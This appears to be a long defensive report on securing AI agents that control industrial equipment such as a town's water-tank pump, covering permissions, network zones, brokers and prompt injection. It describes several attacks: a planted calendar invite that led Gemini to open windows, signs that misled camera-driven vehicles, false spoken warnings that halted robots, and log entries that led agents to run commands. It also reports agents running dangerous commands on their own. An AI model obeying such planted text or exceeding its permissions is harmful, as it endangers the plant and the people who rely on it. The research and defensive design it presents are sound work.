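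The system should check an agent's permissions at every call. In one of the agencies' invented examples, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker takes over one of its components and uses those permissions to reach account functions that should have required a new check. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes systems that check permissions at a gateway, which intercepts each tool call before it runs. The survey also recommends tying permissions to specific actions instead of to a user's identity. For the tank, the gateway should look up the current list of permissions at each call, so that the agent can't use a permission after an engineer removes it.

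The fourth control is to send the requester's rights with the request. Suppose a contractor asks the agent directly to fill the tank. The gateway refuses because the contractor has no right to set the pumping, even though the agent does. The same check would have protected the firewall logs in the agencies' example of the software-patching agent, because the employee who asked for the clean-up was outside the privileged group.

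Giving the agent only the rights of the person making the request doesn't help if an operator asks it to set tomorrow's pumping and it reads the contractor's false entry in the log while doing so, because the request correctly carries the operator's rights. A stricter system could limit the agent to the rights shared by everyone whose text it has read. But contractors can't set the pumping, so the agent couldn't either once it had read the log, and reading the log was the main reason to have an agent.

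Logs should record the agent and the person it acted for as two separate identities. If the agent uses an operator's account, a pump start at 2 a.m. looks the same in the log whether the operator or the agent ordered it. The agencies also advise against letting agents write to the logs that record their actions, since a misled agent could erase the evidence.

The US standards agency, NIST, is at an early stage of work on the same controls. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft that NIST published in February, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The project would cover how to tell agents from people, grant them permissions, link them to the users they act for, log their actions and track where their data came from. The planned result is a practical guide with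 worked examples.

In the draft, NIST also asks for advice on open questions, including how to set least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable". Setting least privilege is easy for the tank's agent, whose job is narrow, but much harder for an agent that helps engineers with whatever comes up. The draft's suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development, and none involves industrial equipment. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk in November, reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. A utility choosing an agent now can ask a supplier the draft's questions, but it can't yet ask the supplier to comply with a finished NIST guide.

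### The May 2026 guidance

The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five kinds.

| Kind of risk | What it covers | A case at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access, or a stolen identity | The agent can change the high mark as well as the pumping |
| Design and configuration | Insecure setup, such as checking permissions only at start-up | The agent keeps access to a valve after an engineer has withdrawn it |
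| Behaviour | Unintended ways of reaching a goal, or manipulation by an attacker | The agent saves electricity by leaving the tank nearly empty |
| Structural | Failures that spread between connected agents and tools | Another agent's wrong demand forecast leads to too little pumping |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace to a cause | Records show that the pump started but not which log entry prompted it |

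In the main privilege example, an organisation lets a procurement agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and staff review these permissions only when they first install the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gains enough of the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record every action under the agent's name.

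The example is fictional, but the same thing could happen to equipment. The minor tool could be one that fetches a weather forecast for the tank's agent. The forecast goes into the same context as the tank level and the log, so it could affect the pump even though nobody would list a weather service among the things that control it. If the agent can write to the whole PLC, a false forecast may do as much harm as an engineer's stolen password.

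The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

A utility could reasonably argue that limiting an agent's permissions makes pumping a low-risk task, if the agent can request only safe levels and something other than the agent enforces that limit. The argument would be much harder to defend if the agent had access to the whole PLC, however well it had performed so far.

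### Whether existing cyber security is enough

The agencies also argue that organisations should manage agent security within their existing cyber security, because AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of 14,353 MCP servers, supports this view. The most common fault by far was exposure to a network without authentication, which affected about 7% of the servers after correction for false alarms. The census found no cases of tool poisoning, a much-discussed attack in which someone hides instructions for the model in a tool's description.

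A census of servers can find a missing login, but it can't find an agent that acted on a false log entry, because the server in that case has no fault. A low count of poisoned tools therefore doesn't show that planted text in logs, emails or web pages is rare.

The guidance itself warns that controls designed for people don't always suit agents, that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature. Padilla goes further and argues that some weaknesses of MCP, such as instructions in tool descriptions, have no direct counterpart in web security.

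The agencies are right that the existing security team should do this work. A separate AI security team would need the same inventory, access records and incident plans, and attackers could exploit anything neither team covered. Existing methods also limit what a misled agent can do, but they are weaker at judging whether an agent should use a permission it holds. Dishonest employees pose the same problem, but they usually need a motive, while an honest agent may misuse a permission just because it read a convincing paragraph.

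The agencies' argument also leaves out the process engineers needed when an agent controls physical equipment. A security specialist can ensure that only the agent sets the tank's level, but a process engineer has to decide which levels are safe. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that examines how harm can arise from the way a system's parts interact. It also refers readers to CISA's separate guide for industrial systems. A utility should therefore have its security staff and process engineers approve the agent's permissions together.

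### Two tools for the tank

A contractor can build the engineers' judgment into the agent's tools. The approved list lets the tank's agent change the pumping, and the contractor could provide this with either of two tools. One writes any value to any control point, meaning any setting in the PLC that a client can change. The other accepts only a target level between 50% and 85% of the tank's capacity, and the PLC runs or stops the pump to reach it.

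The general tool has the same flaw as the compiler. The model supplies the name of a control point, and the PLC checks only whether the tool server may write there. A false log entry could therefore lead the agent to raise the high mark or switch off an alarm. The narrow tool doesn't accept a name. It works much like one of Hardy's capabilities, because its permission covers only the target level of one tank.

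The tank holds 600 m³, so the 50% and 85% limits are 300 m³ and 510 m³. The agent can request only a volume between those limits, even if its reasoning is wrong. If the tank contains 420 m³, the agent can request at most another 90 m³, which takes a little over an hour to pump and leaves 90 m³ of the tank empty.

| Situation | General tool | Narrow tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for 600 m³ | The PLC receives the request | The tool rejects it |
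| The agent tries to raise the high mark | The mark changes | The tool offers no way to do it |
| The sensor reads 200 m³ when the tank holds 420 m³ | The tank may overflow | The tank may overflow |
| The agent picks 85% on a day when 60% is the safe maximum | The PLC receives the request | The PLC receives the request |
| The agent sends nothing | The last setting stays | The last setting stays |

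The tool server has to enforce the range in ordinary code that the agent can't edit, because the model may not follow an instruction to stay below 85%. The agent also must not have a general tool that would let it bypass the range.

An out-of-range request should fail and alert staff instead of being quietly reduced to the 85% limit. A request for 95% suggests that the model has made a mistake or that someone is manipulating it. One error in the PLC experiment was that a model made the same increase twice. Using a target also avoids this error, because setting the target to 70% twice has the same effect as setting it once.

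With the narrow range, the pump can stay off for at most five and a quarter hours, the time the tank takes to fall from 510 to 300 m³ at the town's steady use of 40 m³/h. The simple timer described earlier left eight hours between runs because it let the tank fall to 100 m³. An agent with the narrow tool therefore has less freedom to move pumping into cheap hours, and the timer may save the utility more money.

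A permitted value can also be the wrong one. Suppose a crew is repairing a leak in the tank wall and needs the water below 60%, or 360 m³. The agent reads a false log entry that the repair is finished and sets the target to 85%. The tool accepts this target, which would be fine on most days. An attacker could also get the agent to choose 50% just before a planned power cut, leaving the town with 7.5 hours of water instead of the 12.75 hours it would have at 85%. Limits on the tool can't catch either choice, because whether the value is safe depends on what is happening that day, but an operator who knows about the repair or the power cut might.

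The agent might also send no command, because of a false entry, a failed model or an expired credential. If the last target was 50%, for a repair that ended on Tuesday, the PLC will keep the tank half full until someone notices. Permissions can only stop the agent from setting a bad target, so the utility also needs commands that expire and a default level for the PLC to return to.

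## Separating networks when an agent connects them

The narrow tool protects the tank only if the agent has no other way to reach the PLC. If the agent's server shares an open network with the controllers, anyone who breaks into that server can bypass the tool and send commands directly, and a PLC that can't check who sent them will carry them out. Plants guard against this with segmentation, which divides the network into zones separated by firewalls. Segmentation works well against an intruder who moves from one computer to the next, but less well when an agent takes in text from one zone and sends commands to another, because the firewall has to permit both connections.

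### Zones and conduits

The main international standard for securing industrial control systems is the IEC 62443 series. In the part on risk assessment, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) requires owners to divide a system into zones and conduits, assess the risk to each, set a target security level for each and document the resulting requirements. A zone is a group of devices with the same security requirements. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connects zones and has its own requirements.

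The tank's PLC and operator screen could form one zone, and the office computers, email and maintenance log could form another. A conduit between the two zones would carry tank levels to the office. The float switch needs no conduit because it is wired straight to the pump's power supply.

According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, a single PLC can easily connect to ten or more conduits, and after drawing the zones, owners still have to compare the security level each zone has reached with its target. Plants enforce the divisions between zones with several kinds of barrier.

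| Barrier | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall between zones | Connections that no rule permits | Staff must keep the rules current |
| Buffer network | Direct connections between office and plant | Extra servers, and data that may be slightly out of date |
| Jump host | Remote logins by any other route | Slower support, and one login worth stealing |
| One-way gateway | All traffic into the plant through that link | No remote commands, repairs or updates over it |

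The buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), sits between the office and the plant. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies explain how to use one in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026). The plant copies its historian, the database of past readings, to a second historian in the DMZ. Office staff query the copy, so their computers never connect to plant equipment.

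A jump host is a closely guarded computer in the DMZ that serves as the only entrance for remote access. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US departments and agencies, strongly recommends one because it puts a user login in front of old equipment that has none. However, a jump host can't evaluate what users do once they are in. SANS says that for remote access in general, a second login check confirms who has connected but not how their actions might affect the process.

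A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, so a configuration mistake can't make it carry data the other way. NIST notes that a gateway between levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model may protect the controllers from an attack on anything above them. The gateway controls only the direction of data, though, so it will still pass on a false tank reading. NCSC advises against installing two diodes, one in each direction, with ordinary software handling the incoming data, because that restores the inward path the hardware was meant to remove.

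### How the barriers wear down

Plants rely on these barriers partly because the equipment behind them is old. NCSC wants owners to treat obsolete devices as untrusted and to use segmentation as a temporary measure while they plan replacements. But NIST acknowledges that replacing such equipment in the short or medium term is sometimes neither affordable nor technically feasible, so plants can end up relying on segmentation for years.

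Meanwhile, people keep adding ways into these networks. A pump supplier wants remote access for maintenance, the billing department wants meter data, and an engineer installs a radio link that never appears on the network diagram. In NCSC's example, a plant with an undivided network gives a contractor remote access to service one machine, and the contractor can then reach every other device on the network. SANS traces much of today's exposure to remote access that companies set up hastily in 2020 and never redid properly. Half of the incidents in its 2025 survey began with unauthorised external access, while fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls such as session recording or real-time approval.

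Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* reports that the security company found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of its assessments. *Launched*, Dragos' announcement of its annual review, reports that 73% of all the incidents it has responded to involved stolen credentials for a jump host or a virtual private network (an encrypted remote connection). Dragos' customers aren't a random sample of plants. The second figure means that these entrances need more than a password. It isn't evidence against using jump hosts, since a plant with only one entrance should expect intruders to try it.

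CISA's zero trust guide says segmentation alone is "not foolproof", because people bridge air gaps, misconfigure networks and write rules that permit too much. Zero trust means checking each request instead of giving a user or device access just because of where it is on the network. This helps against an intruder moving around inside a zone, which a firewall between zones can't prevent. However, some PLCs can't support the necessary checks. NIST suggests applying zero trust mainly to compatible devices, typically at level 3 and above and in the DMZ.

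CISA describes how some systems can set read and write permissions for each data point in a PLC. For the tank, the utility could let the agent's tool server write the target level but only read the high mark. The narrow tool imposes the same limit in its own code, but if someone broke into the tool server and changed that code, the PLC, or a gateway in front of it, would still enforce the permission.

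Tight controls can also lock out the people who need to act. CISA insists on emergency accounts that let operators bypass normal checks when safety requires it, and NCSC wants every use of these accounts to trigger the highest-priority alarm. An agent should never have one of these accounts.

### The path through the agent

Suppose the utility has done all this properly. The maintenance log is in the office zone, the PLC is in the plant zone, and the agent runs on a server in the DMZ. One firewall rule lets the agent read the log, and another lets it send a target level to the PLC through the narrow tool. No rule lets the office or any contractor connect to the PLC.

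Someone uses a contractor's account to add a false entry to the log, saying that the level sensor has been reading high since a repair. The agent reads the entry over one permitted connection and requests a higher target, because the entry implies that the tank holds less water than the sensor shows. The request reaches the PLC over the other permitted connection, from the right server and in the right format. The false entry makes the pump run longer, although nothing in the office zone connected directly to the plant.

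Correcting the firewall rules would not prevent this. A firewall checks addresses, ports and protocols against its rules, and a more advanced one can also inspect the command itself. The NCSC recommends such inspection because it can distinguish reads from writes. The utility could use it to block every write from the agent, but the agent could then only advise. If the utility allows writes to the target level, the firewall can check the number but not the model's reason for choosing it.

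People have always carried information between zones this way. An operator who believes a false log entry or phone call can also change the pumping, and firewalls were never meant to prevent that. But an operator may know the contractor and call to check, whereas the agent may simply act on the entry. If the agent also reads email or web pages, strangers can reach it without access to the log.

A connection opened from inside the plant can still bring in commands from outside. NCSC recommends that all connections start inside the plant, so that no plant computer has to accept connections from outside. Suppose the contractor puts the agent's software in the plant zone and uses a model in a supplier's cloud. The software follows the recommendation by opening the connection, and the model's reply, which contains the tool call, comes back over it. Outsiders have nothing to connect to, which is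 useful, but the decision about the pump still comes from outside. A one-way gateway would block the reply, so the agent could not work.

An agent that can read plant data and fetch web pages could also leak that data, because a planted instruction could lead it to include the data in a web request. CISA counts network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams among the plant data most valuable to attackers. NIST advises making outbound firewall rules as strict as inbound ones, though practice varies considerably. An agent that schedules pumping, for example, does not need to contact arbitrary websites.

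### Designs that narrow the path

Three designs reduce what can travel from the log to the pump. They build on advice for ordinary industrial systems, which CISA and NCSC support with engineering reasons, not tests on agents. More specific guidance may follow, since NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed adding or expanding material on AI and zero trust in the next edition of its industrial guide.

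In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners prefer designs that send necessary data or summaries out of the plant without giving the AI system standing access to it. They suggest one-way transfers and audited staging areas, where data waits before going to the business network. Under this design, the tank's PLC would send its readings to a historian, which would copy them to the DMZ. An agent in the office would read the copy along with the log and draft a schedule, which an operator would enter.

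This stops the agent from sending any command, whether it has made a mistake or someone has manipulated it. It also prevents an intruder who takes over the agent's server from using it to reach the plant. An operator who believes a bad schedule can still carry it out, and a false reading from the plant will still mislead the agent. The data will also be slightly out of date. If the copy updates every 15 minutes, the tank can gain at most 20 m³ between updates, about 3% of its capacity, which hardly matters for tomorrow's schedule.

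A utility that wants automatic commands can split the work between two agents. The first reads the log and emails but has no access to the plant. It sends short messages to the second, which commands the pump and never receives free text. Each message has fixed fields, such as the tank's number, one of four conditions (normal, sensor fault, repair, planned power cut) and a duration from zero to seven days.

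NCSC recommends checking data at such boundaries against a "known good" pattern, so that anything with an unexpected structure or value fails. The recommendation is for industrial protocols, but the method suits messages between agents equally well. A planted paragraph can't reach the commanding agent, because no field in the format can hold it. With four conditions and eight durations, only 32 messages are possible for each tank, so an engineer can work out the worst result of every one, which nobody could do for free text.

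A false statement still gets through if it fits the format. The false report of a finished repair, described earlier, may lead the reading agent to send "normal", and the commanding agent may then fill the tank. The design also fails if someone adds a "notes" field for convenience or gives both agents a shared memory. The NCSC warns that a field can hide encoded content, and advises decoding and checking that content.

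When the messages are this simple, the part that issues commands may not need a language model. A conventional optimiser can take a tank number, a condition and a duration as input, and it can't follow a planted instruction. WaterAdmin, described earlier, divides the work in a similar way.

A broker is a separate program in the DMZ that checks each of the agent's requests and passes on to the PLC only those that meet its rules. The agent has no direct connection to the PLC. NCSC recommends brokered connections for outside suppliers who need access to plant equipment, and an agent can use the same arrangement. CISA wants new connections for AI to go through a plant's existing DMZ or jump host, which avoids creating a special route that nobody else monitors.

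A broker can repeat the narrow tool's range check on a machine that the agent's server can't alter. It can also check requests against information the agent doesn't control. If an operator has recorded a limit of 60% during the repair, the broker can refuse a target of 85% regardless of what the log contains. The broker therefore stops out-of-range requests, requests for other settings and requests that violate a recorded limit. It still lets a wrong target through if the target breaks no rule, for example when nobody has recorded the repair.

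The broker becomes an attractive target because anyone who controls it can command every tank it serves. NCSC stresses that such a system must be actively updated and use modern authentication. If the broker or a firewall decrypts traffic to inspect it, an intruder on that device can read it too.

The utility could also open the connection only when the agent submits its schedule. The NCSC recommends this kind of just-in-time access, which limits intruders much as short-lived credentials do. It gives little protection against planted text, because the false entry can stay in the log until the connection opens.

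A utility can combine the designs. A reading agent could send fixed messages to an optimiser, whose requests would go through a broker. But each addition gives the utility another server to update and another point of failure, which may be too much for a small utility with one part-time technician. The design that only sends data out is the simplest of the three and blocks the most.

### What an advisory agent gives up

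NCSC advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over plant equipment. Managers may object that an agent used for monitoring or analysis is hardly worth buying if it can't act, since it was meant to save people work. But NCSC describes its principles as goals, not minimum requirements, so a utility still has to work out how much the separation would cost.

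Suppose a utility has 50 tanks and hundreds of log entries a week, and an operator needs one minute to judge each draft schedule and another half-minute to type it in.

| | Advisory agent outside the plant | Commanding agent inside, with approval | Commanding agent inside, acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the logs | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Judging 50 schedules | 50 minutes a day | 50 minutes a day | None |
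| Entering 50 schedules | 25 minutes a day | None | None |
| Path from the log to the pump | Through an operator | Through an operator and the approval software | Direct |

The advisory agent still reads the logs, but the operator spends 25 more minutes a day typing than with an agent that acts after approval. Someone who enters 50 schedules by hand will also occasionally mistype one. The larger saving of 75 minutes is possible only if the agent acts alone or if operators approve schedules without reading them, which is nearly the same as letting the agent act alone.

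An advisory agent is also slower to react. If a technician reports a faulty sensor at 2 a.m. and no staff are on duty, nobody reads the agent's draft until morning. This delay is usually tolerable for the tank, because 420 m³ lasts the town ten and a half hours and the PLC keeps following its marks. It could matter more at a site with small tanks and no night staff, where a commanding agent behind a broker may be worth its risk, provided the messages it receives are narrow.

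Separation also makes it easier to disconnect an agent when something goes wrong. NCSC asks owners to plan how they would isolate a plant from outside networks, to test the plan regularly, and to consider before adding any connection whether it would make isolation harder. CISA wants each zone to be able to run by itself. If a utility disconnects an advisory agent, it loses the agent's drafts, but its operators have been entering schedules every day and can write their own. If it disconnects a commanding agent, the PLCs keep the last targets they received, and the operators may not have set one for months. The utility can find out how much it depends on the agent by disconnecting it for a day when nothing is wrong.

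## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The attackers who took over cameras, substations and water pumps used weak passwords, stolen logins, open connections and software flaws. Unlike a camera or a PLC, an AI agent acts on instructions written in ordinary language, so an attacker can try to control it with a few sentences in a work order or an email. Device security has almost no precedent for this kind of attack, and the closest comparison comes from websites.

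So far, the attacker in the tank example has mostly lied, for instance about a faulty sensor. In prompt injection, the attacker gives the agent orders, such as to raise the target level whatever the sensor reads. Lies and orders can be hard to tell apart, since a well-planted order often looks like a routine notice. The distinction still matters because some defences that stop orders do nothing about lies.

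### Why SQL injection has a cure

Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site builds each query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor typed into a text box. If the visitor typed more SQL, the database runs that too. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder and the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the command's structure before it receives the text, so the text can only fill the placeholder.

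The agent's software joins the standing instructions, the operator's request and the maintenance log into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the language model predicts what comes next. As David C explained in December 2025, nothing in current models enforces a boundary between instructions and data within that sequence. Developers can put markers around the log's text or train the model to give it less weight, but the markers are just more tokens. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

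This argument is about guarantees and leaves open how often attacks succeed. People also take in orders and information the same way, and most don't obey a stranger's note. A well-trained model might likewise ignore planted text almost every time. But an engineer can only test the model and count failures, whereas they can show that a parameterised query will never run a visitor's text as a command.

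How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has. With the tank's narrow tool, that attacker could choose any level between 50% and 85%.

### The text a plant agent reads

An agent at a plant reads more kinds of text than its buyers may expect.

| Text | Who can write it | What planted text might do |
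|---|---|---|
| Alarm messages | Engineers, and anyone whose input ends up in an error message | Lead the agent to dismiss a real alarm or react to a false one |
| Device names | Installers, and whoever controls a device that announces its own name | Put an instruction in every equipment list the agent reads |
| Work orders and maintenance notes | Technicians and contractors | Change a schedule or report an unfinished repair as done |
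| Manuals and data sheets | Manufacturers, and websites that host copies | Supply a wrong limit that stays in use for years |
| Supplier email | Anyone who knows the address | Request a change in a supplier's name |

Device names are the easiest to overlook, because people think of them as labels. To the model they are text like any other.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested documents much like these. They gave five models synthetic data sheets, maintenance notes and supplier quotes, and asked for structured documents such as work orders. Planted instructions succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). The instructions worked less often inside the source document (57.0%) than at the end of the prompt (73.2%), but a contractor can usually change only the document.

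Some kinds of planted instructions worked much more often than others. On the maintenance task, instructions to replace a true fact with a false one worked in 97% of trials, while instructions to leave something out worked in 27%. The most resistant model, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family, followed 10.7% of planted instructions overall but 45% of those that altered a fact. Watson and colleagues suggest that an instruction to alter a fact looks like the ordinary corrections users make all the time.

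Three of the five models were small open-weight ones, which raised the average, and nobody carried out the resulting work orders. The result for altered facts is still a concern for the tank, because an agent that reads a maintenance log is supposed to accept corrections.

### The Gemini demonstration

In the clearest case involving a product and physical equipment, Nassi, Cohen and Yair used Google's Gemini assistant to turn off the lights, switch on a boiler and open the windows in an apartment (*Invitation Is All You Need*, 2025). The attacker only had to be able to send the victim a calendar invitation, and needed no password or access to the home network.

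The invitation's title contained the planted instructions. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the model's context along with the rest of the calendar, and Gemini then called the tool that controls the home. The calendar tool could not control the windows, but Gemini had access to both tools, and text from the calendar led it to use the home controls. In some demonstrations the device moved only after the user's next ordinary reply, so the user would have had little reason to blame the calendar.

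Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 scenarios in all, using invitations, emails and shared documents, and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical for users. They told Google in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and deployed fixes before the findings became public. Gemini now asks for confirmation before sensitive operations, including controlling devices. Google also improved its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held. The group then lowered its threat ratings to between very low and medium.

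Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, even though they had opened a window. But it responded quickly, and its response supports the earlier point that a supplier can repair a hosted model for everyone at once.

Confirmation is the most useful repair for physical equipment because it doesn't depend on recognising the planted text. It probably works better in a home than at a utility. A request to open the windows will surprise someone who has just asked about Tuesday's meetings. But an operator who approves 50 pumping schedules a day expects requests to change a tank's level, so a planted one would look routine.

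### Signs, voices and teams of robots

An attacker can plant text in view of an agent's camera without sending the agent anything. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs in view of drones and vehicles whose models interpret images. A one-word sign failed to make a simulated car drive on past pedestrians until the researchers changed its colours. They therefore searched for effective combinations of words, colours, size and position, and tested each sign on many images of a scene.

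The signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of simulated trials for a drone tracking an object, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for an emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded at least 87% of the time. The attacker needed somewhere to put the sign and a chance to test signs on the model beforehand. A plant agent that reads gauges or equipment labels from photographs would be vulnerable to the same attack.

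A larger model isn't necessarily safer. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) planted instructions in text that a simulated wheeled robot read through its camera. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed all three forms of the instruction in every run, while an 8-billion-parameter version completely resisted one form. Because Dorzhiev tested only one model of each size, the result doesn't justify preferring small models, but it is a reason to test each model individually.

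An attacker may want only to stop a machine. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short, plausible safety warnings into the speech transcripts that a simulated household robot received. A hidden loudspeaker would be enough to do this in a real building. Three different warnings stopped the robot in 79% to 98% of trials, depending on the model. Repeating one warning three times worked less well on all four models, probably because different warnings look like independent evidence of an emergency.

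Steinberg and Gal then tested seven sets of instructions for the model. With the strongest warnings, the robot stopped in 67.6% of trials when it trusted its microphone. Telling the model to treat all speech as unreliable cut this to 11.7%, but each model then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One model rarely halted any more, but it began to acknowledge each warning at length, so the robot still got little done.

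That trade-off applies to the tank too. Someone who plants repeated reports of a leak might persuade the agent to leave the pump off until the town runs out of water. If the utility tells the agent to ignore such reports, the agent will also ignore reports of a real leak. The agent can't tell from the text alone which reports are true, so it needs other evidence, such as a flow meter reading.

Text planted in what one agent sees can also affect another agent. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) reports 252 trials in a simulated kitchen where robots put food in a fridge. One call to a small model, GPT-4o-mini, chose the actions of the whole team. When the researchers planted a false notice in what the first robot saw, the second robot broke objects in all five runs, although nothing it had seen was false. Planting the notice with the second robot never affected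 the first. The researchers suggest this is because the model had already chosen the first robot's action when it reached the notice. But a language model reads its whole prompt before it writes anything, so the order of the robots in the prompt may matter for some other reason.

Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the spread in all five runs of one test. A more carefully worded notice then got through the robots' shared memory, and in one run of five the second robot acted on it. With five runs per condition and one old model, the percentages mean little, but the trials show that planted text can affect other robots through a shared call. A utility with 50 tanks shouldn't schedule them all in a single call, because a note about one tank may change the pumping at another.

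Nagaraja and colleagues also found that the robots finished both the assigned task and the attacker's in 13 of 30 team runs. In those runs, a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would not have noticed the attack.

### Logs and telemetry

Operations agents in computing do work similar to the tank agent's, reading logs and alerts and then changing a running system. Writing to those logs can be easy for an attacker. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), the attacker has no login and no access to the internal network, and only sends traffic to a public service that logs what it receives. The model in that study has no tools and only summarises events for a security analyst, but a misleading summary can still lead the analyst to ignore a break-in. An advisory agent at a water utility could mislead an operator in the same way.

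In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools to read cloud logs and run commands, and intercepted the commands so that nothing changed. The logs contained planted text that looked like a recommended fix. Over 160 trials per model, models ran the planted command in between 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When told to investigate without fixing anything, most models never ran it, though Llama still did in 30% of trials.

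Although Sonnet's result was zero, and it detected the planted text in 72% of trials, it ran other dangerous commands of its own choosing in 19%. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, some of which recorded completed repairs. An agent like that at the tank might repeat last month's emergency pumping because it found the instruction in an old entry.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on agents that run computer networks. The attacks plant text in tickets, alerts and chat messages, often a false approval or a false emergency. When nothing checked their choices, three small models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack trials.

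Fixes applied where data enters the system can also work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry, and agents that read it compromised their own computer clusters. Cleaning the telemetry according to its known structure blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. This method suits alarm codes and device names, which should have a fixed format, much better than a technician's free-text notes.

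| What carries the text | Kind of test | Access the attacker needs | Repair and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | Product, with real home devices | The victim's email address | Confirmations and filters; Google reports that they held |
| Signs | Simulations and a real vehicle | A place within the camera's view | Left to later research |
| Spoken warnings | Simulated robot | A loudspeaker, or access to the transcripts | Instructions to the model; they also suppressed real warnings |
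| One robot's observations | Simulated robot team | A notice that one robot reads | Separate model calls; a reworded notice got through once in five runs |
| Cloud logs | Laboratory, with commands intercepted | An input that causes a logged error | Commercial filters; they caught almost nothing |
| Network tickets and alerts | Laboratory benchmark | Permission to write a ticket or message | An approval check outside the model; no unsafe actions |
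| Plant documents | Laboratory, with synthetic documents | A document that the model will process | None tested |

Attackers have used planted instructions outside research. Shah cites a case from 2025 in which someone inserted a prompt into an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, telling the AI to delete cloud storage and shut down servers. No publicly known attack of this kind outside research has operated physical equipment. The closest public example is the Gemini study, in which researchers opened the apartment's windows.

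### Training and its current success rates

Developers train their models to ignore planted instructions, and the models have become much better at it. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model's largest safety gain for agents over the previous version, Opus 4.8, was in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The rates for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%.

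Results from other 2026 tests vary greatly. The figures below for Opus 4.6 come from one VentureBeat article, and those for Opus 4.8 come from another. The safeguards are protections the developer adds around the model.

| Model | Where it met the text | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding environment | 200 | 0%, without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8%, without safeguards |
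| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but most attacks succeeded in another. A buyer should therefore ask for an attack success rate measured on the kind of text the agent will read and the kind of tools it will use. None of these tests involved a plant's work orders or alarms.

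The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, virtually every attack would have succeeded long before the 200th try. About a fifth still hadn't succeeded by then, so some situations seem to resist persistent attackers while others fail early. The single-attempt success rate can't show which kind of situation a particular plant is in.

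Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, but a contractor who connects the bare model to a PLC through custom software may not get these protections, which Anthropic built for its own browser agent. Safeguards also vary in effectiveness. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, which gave an attacker who adapted to failures 100 attempts in each environment, the first safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. These figures aren't comparable with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, which probably faced a harder test.

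No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a challenge in which some 6,000 attempts failed to get a secret out of an email agent running on Opus 4.6. Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using such agents where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, which would include flooding a basement.

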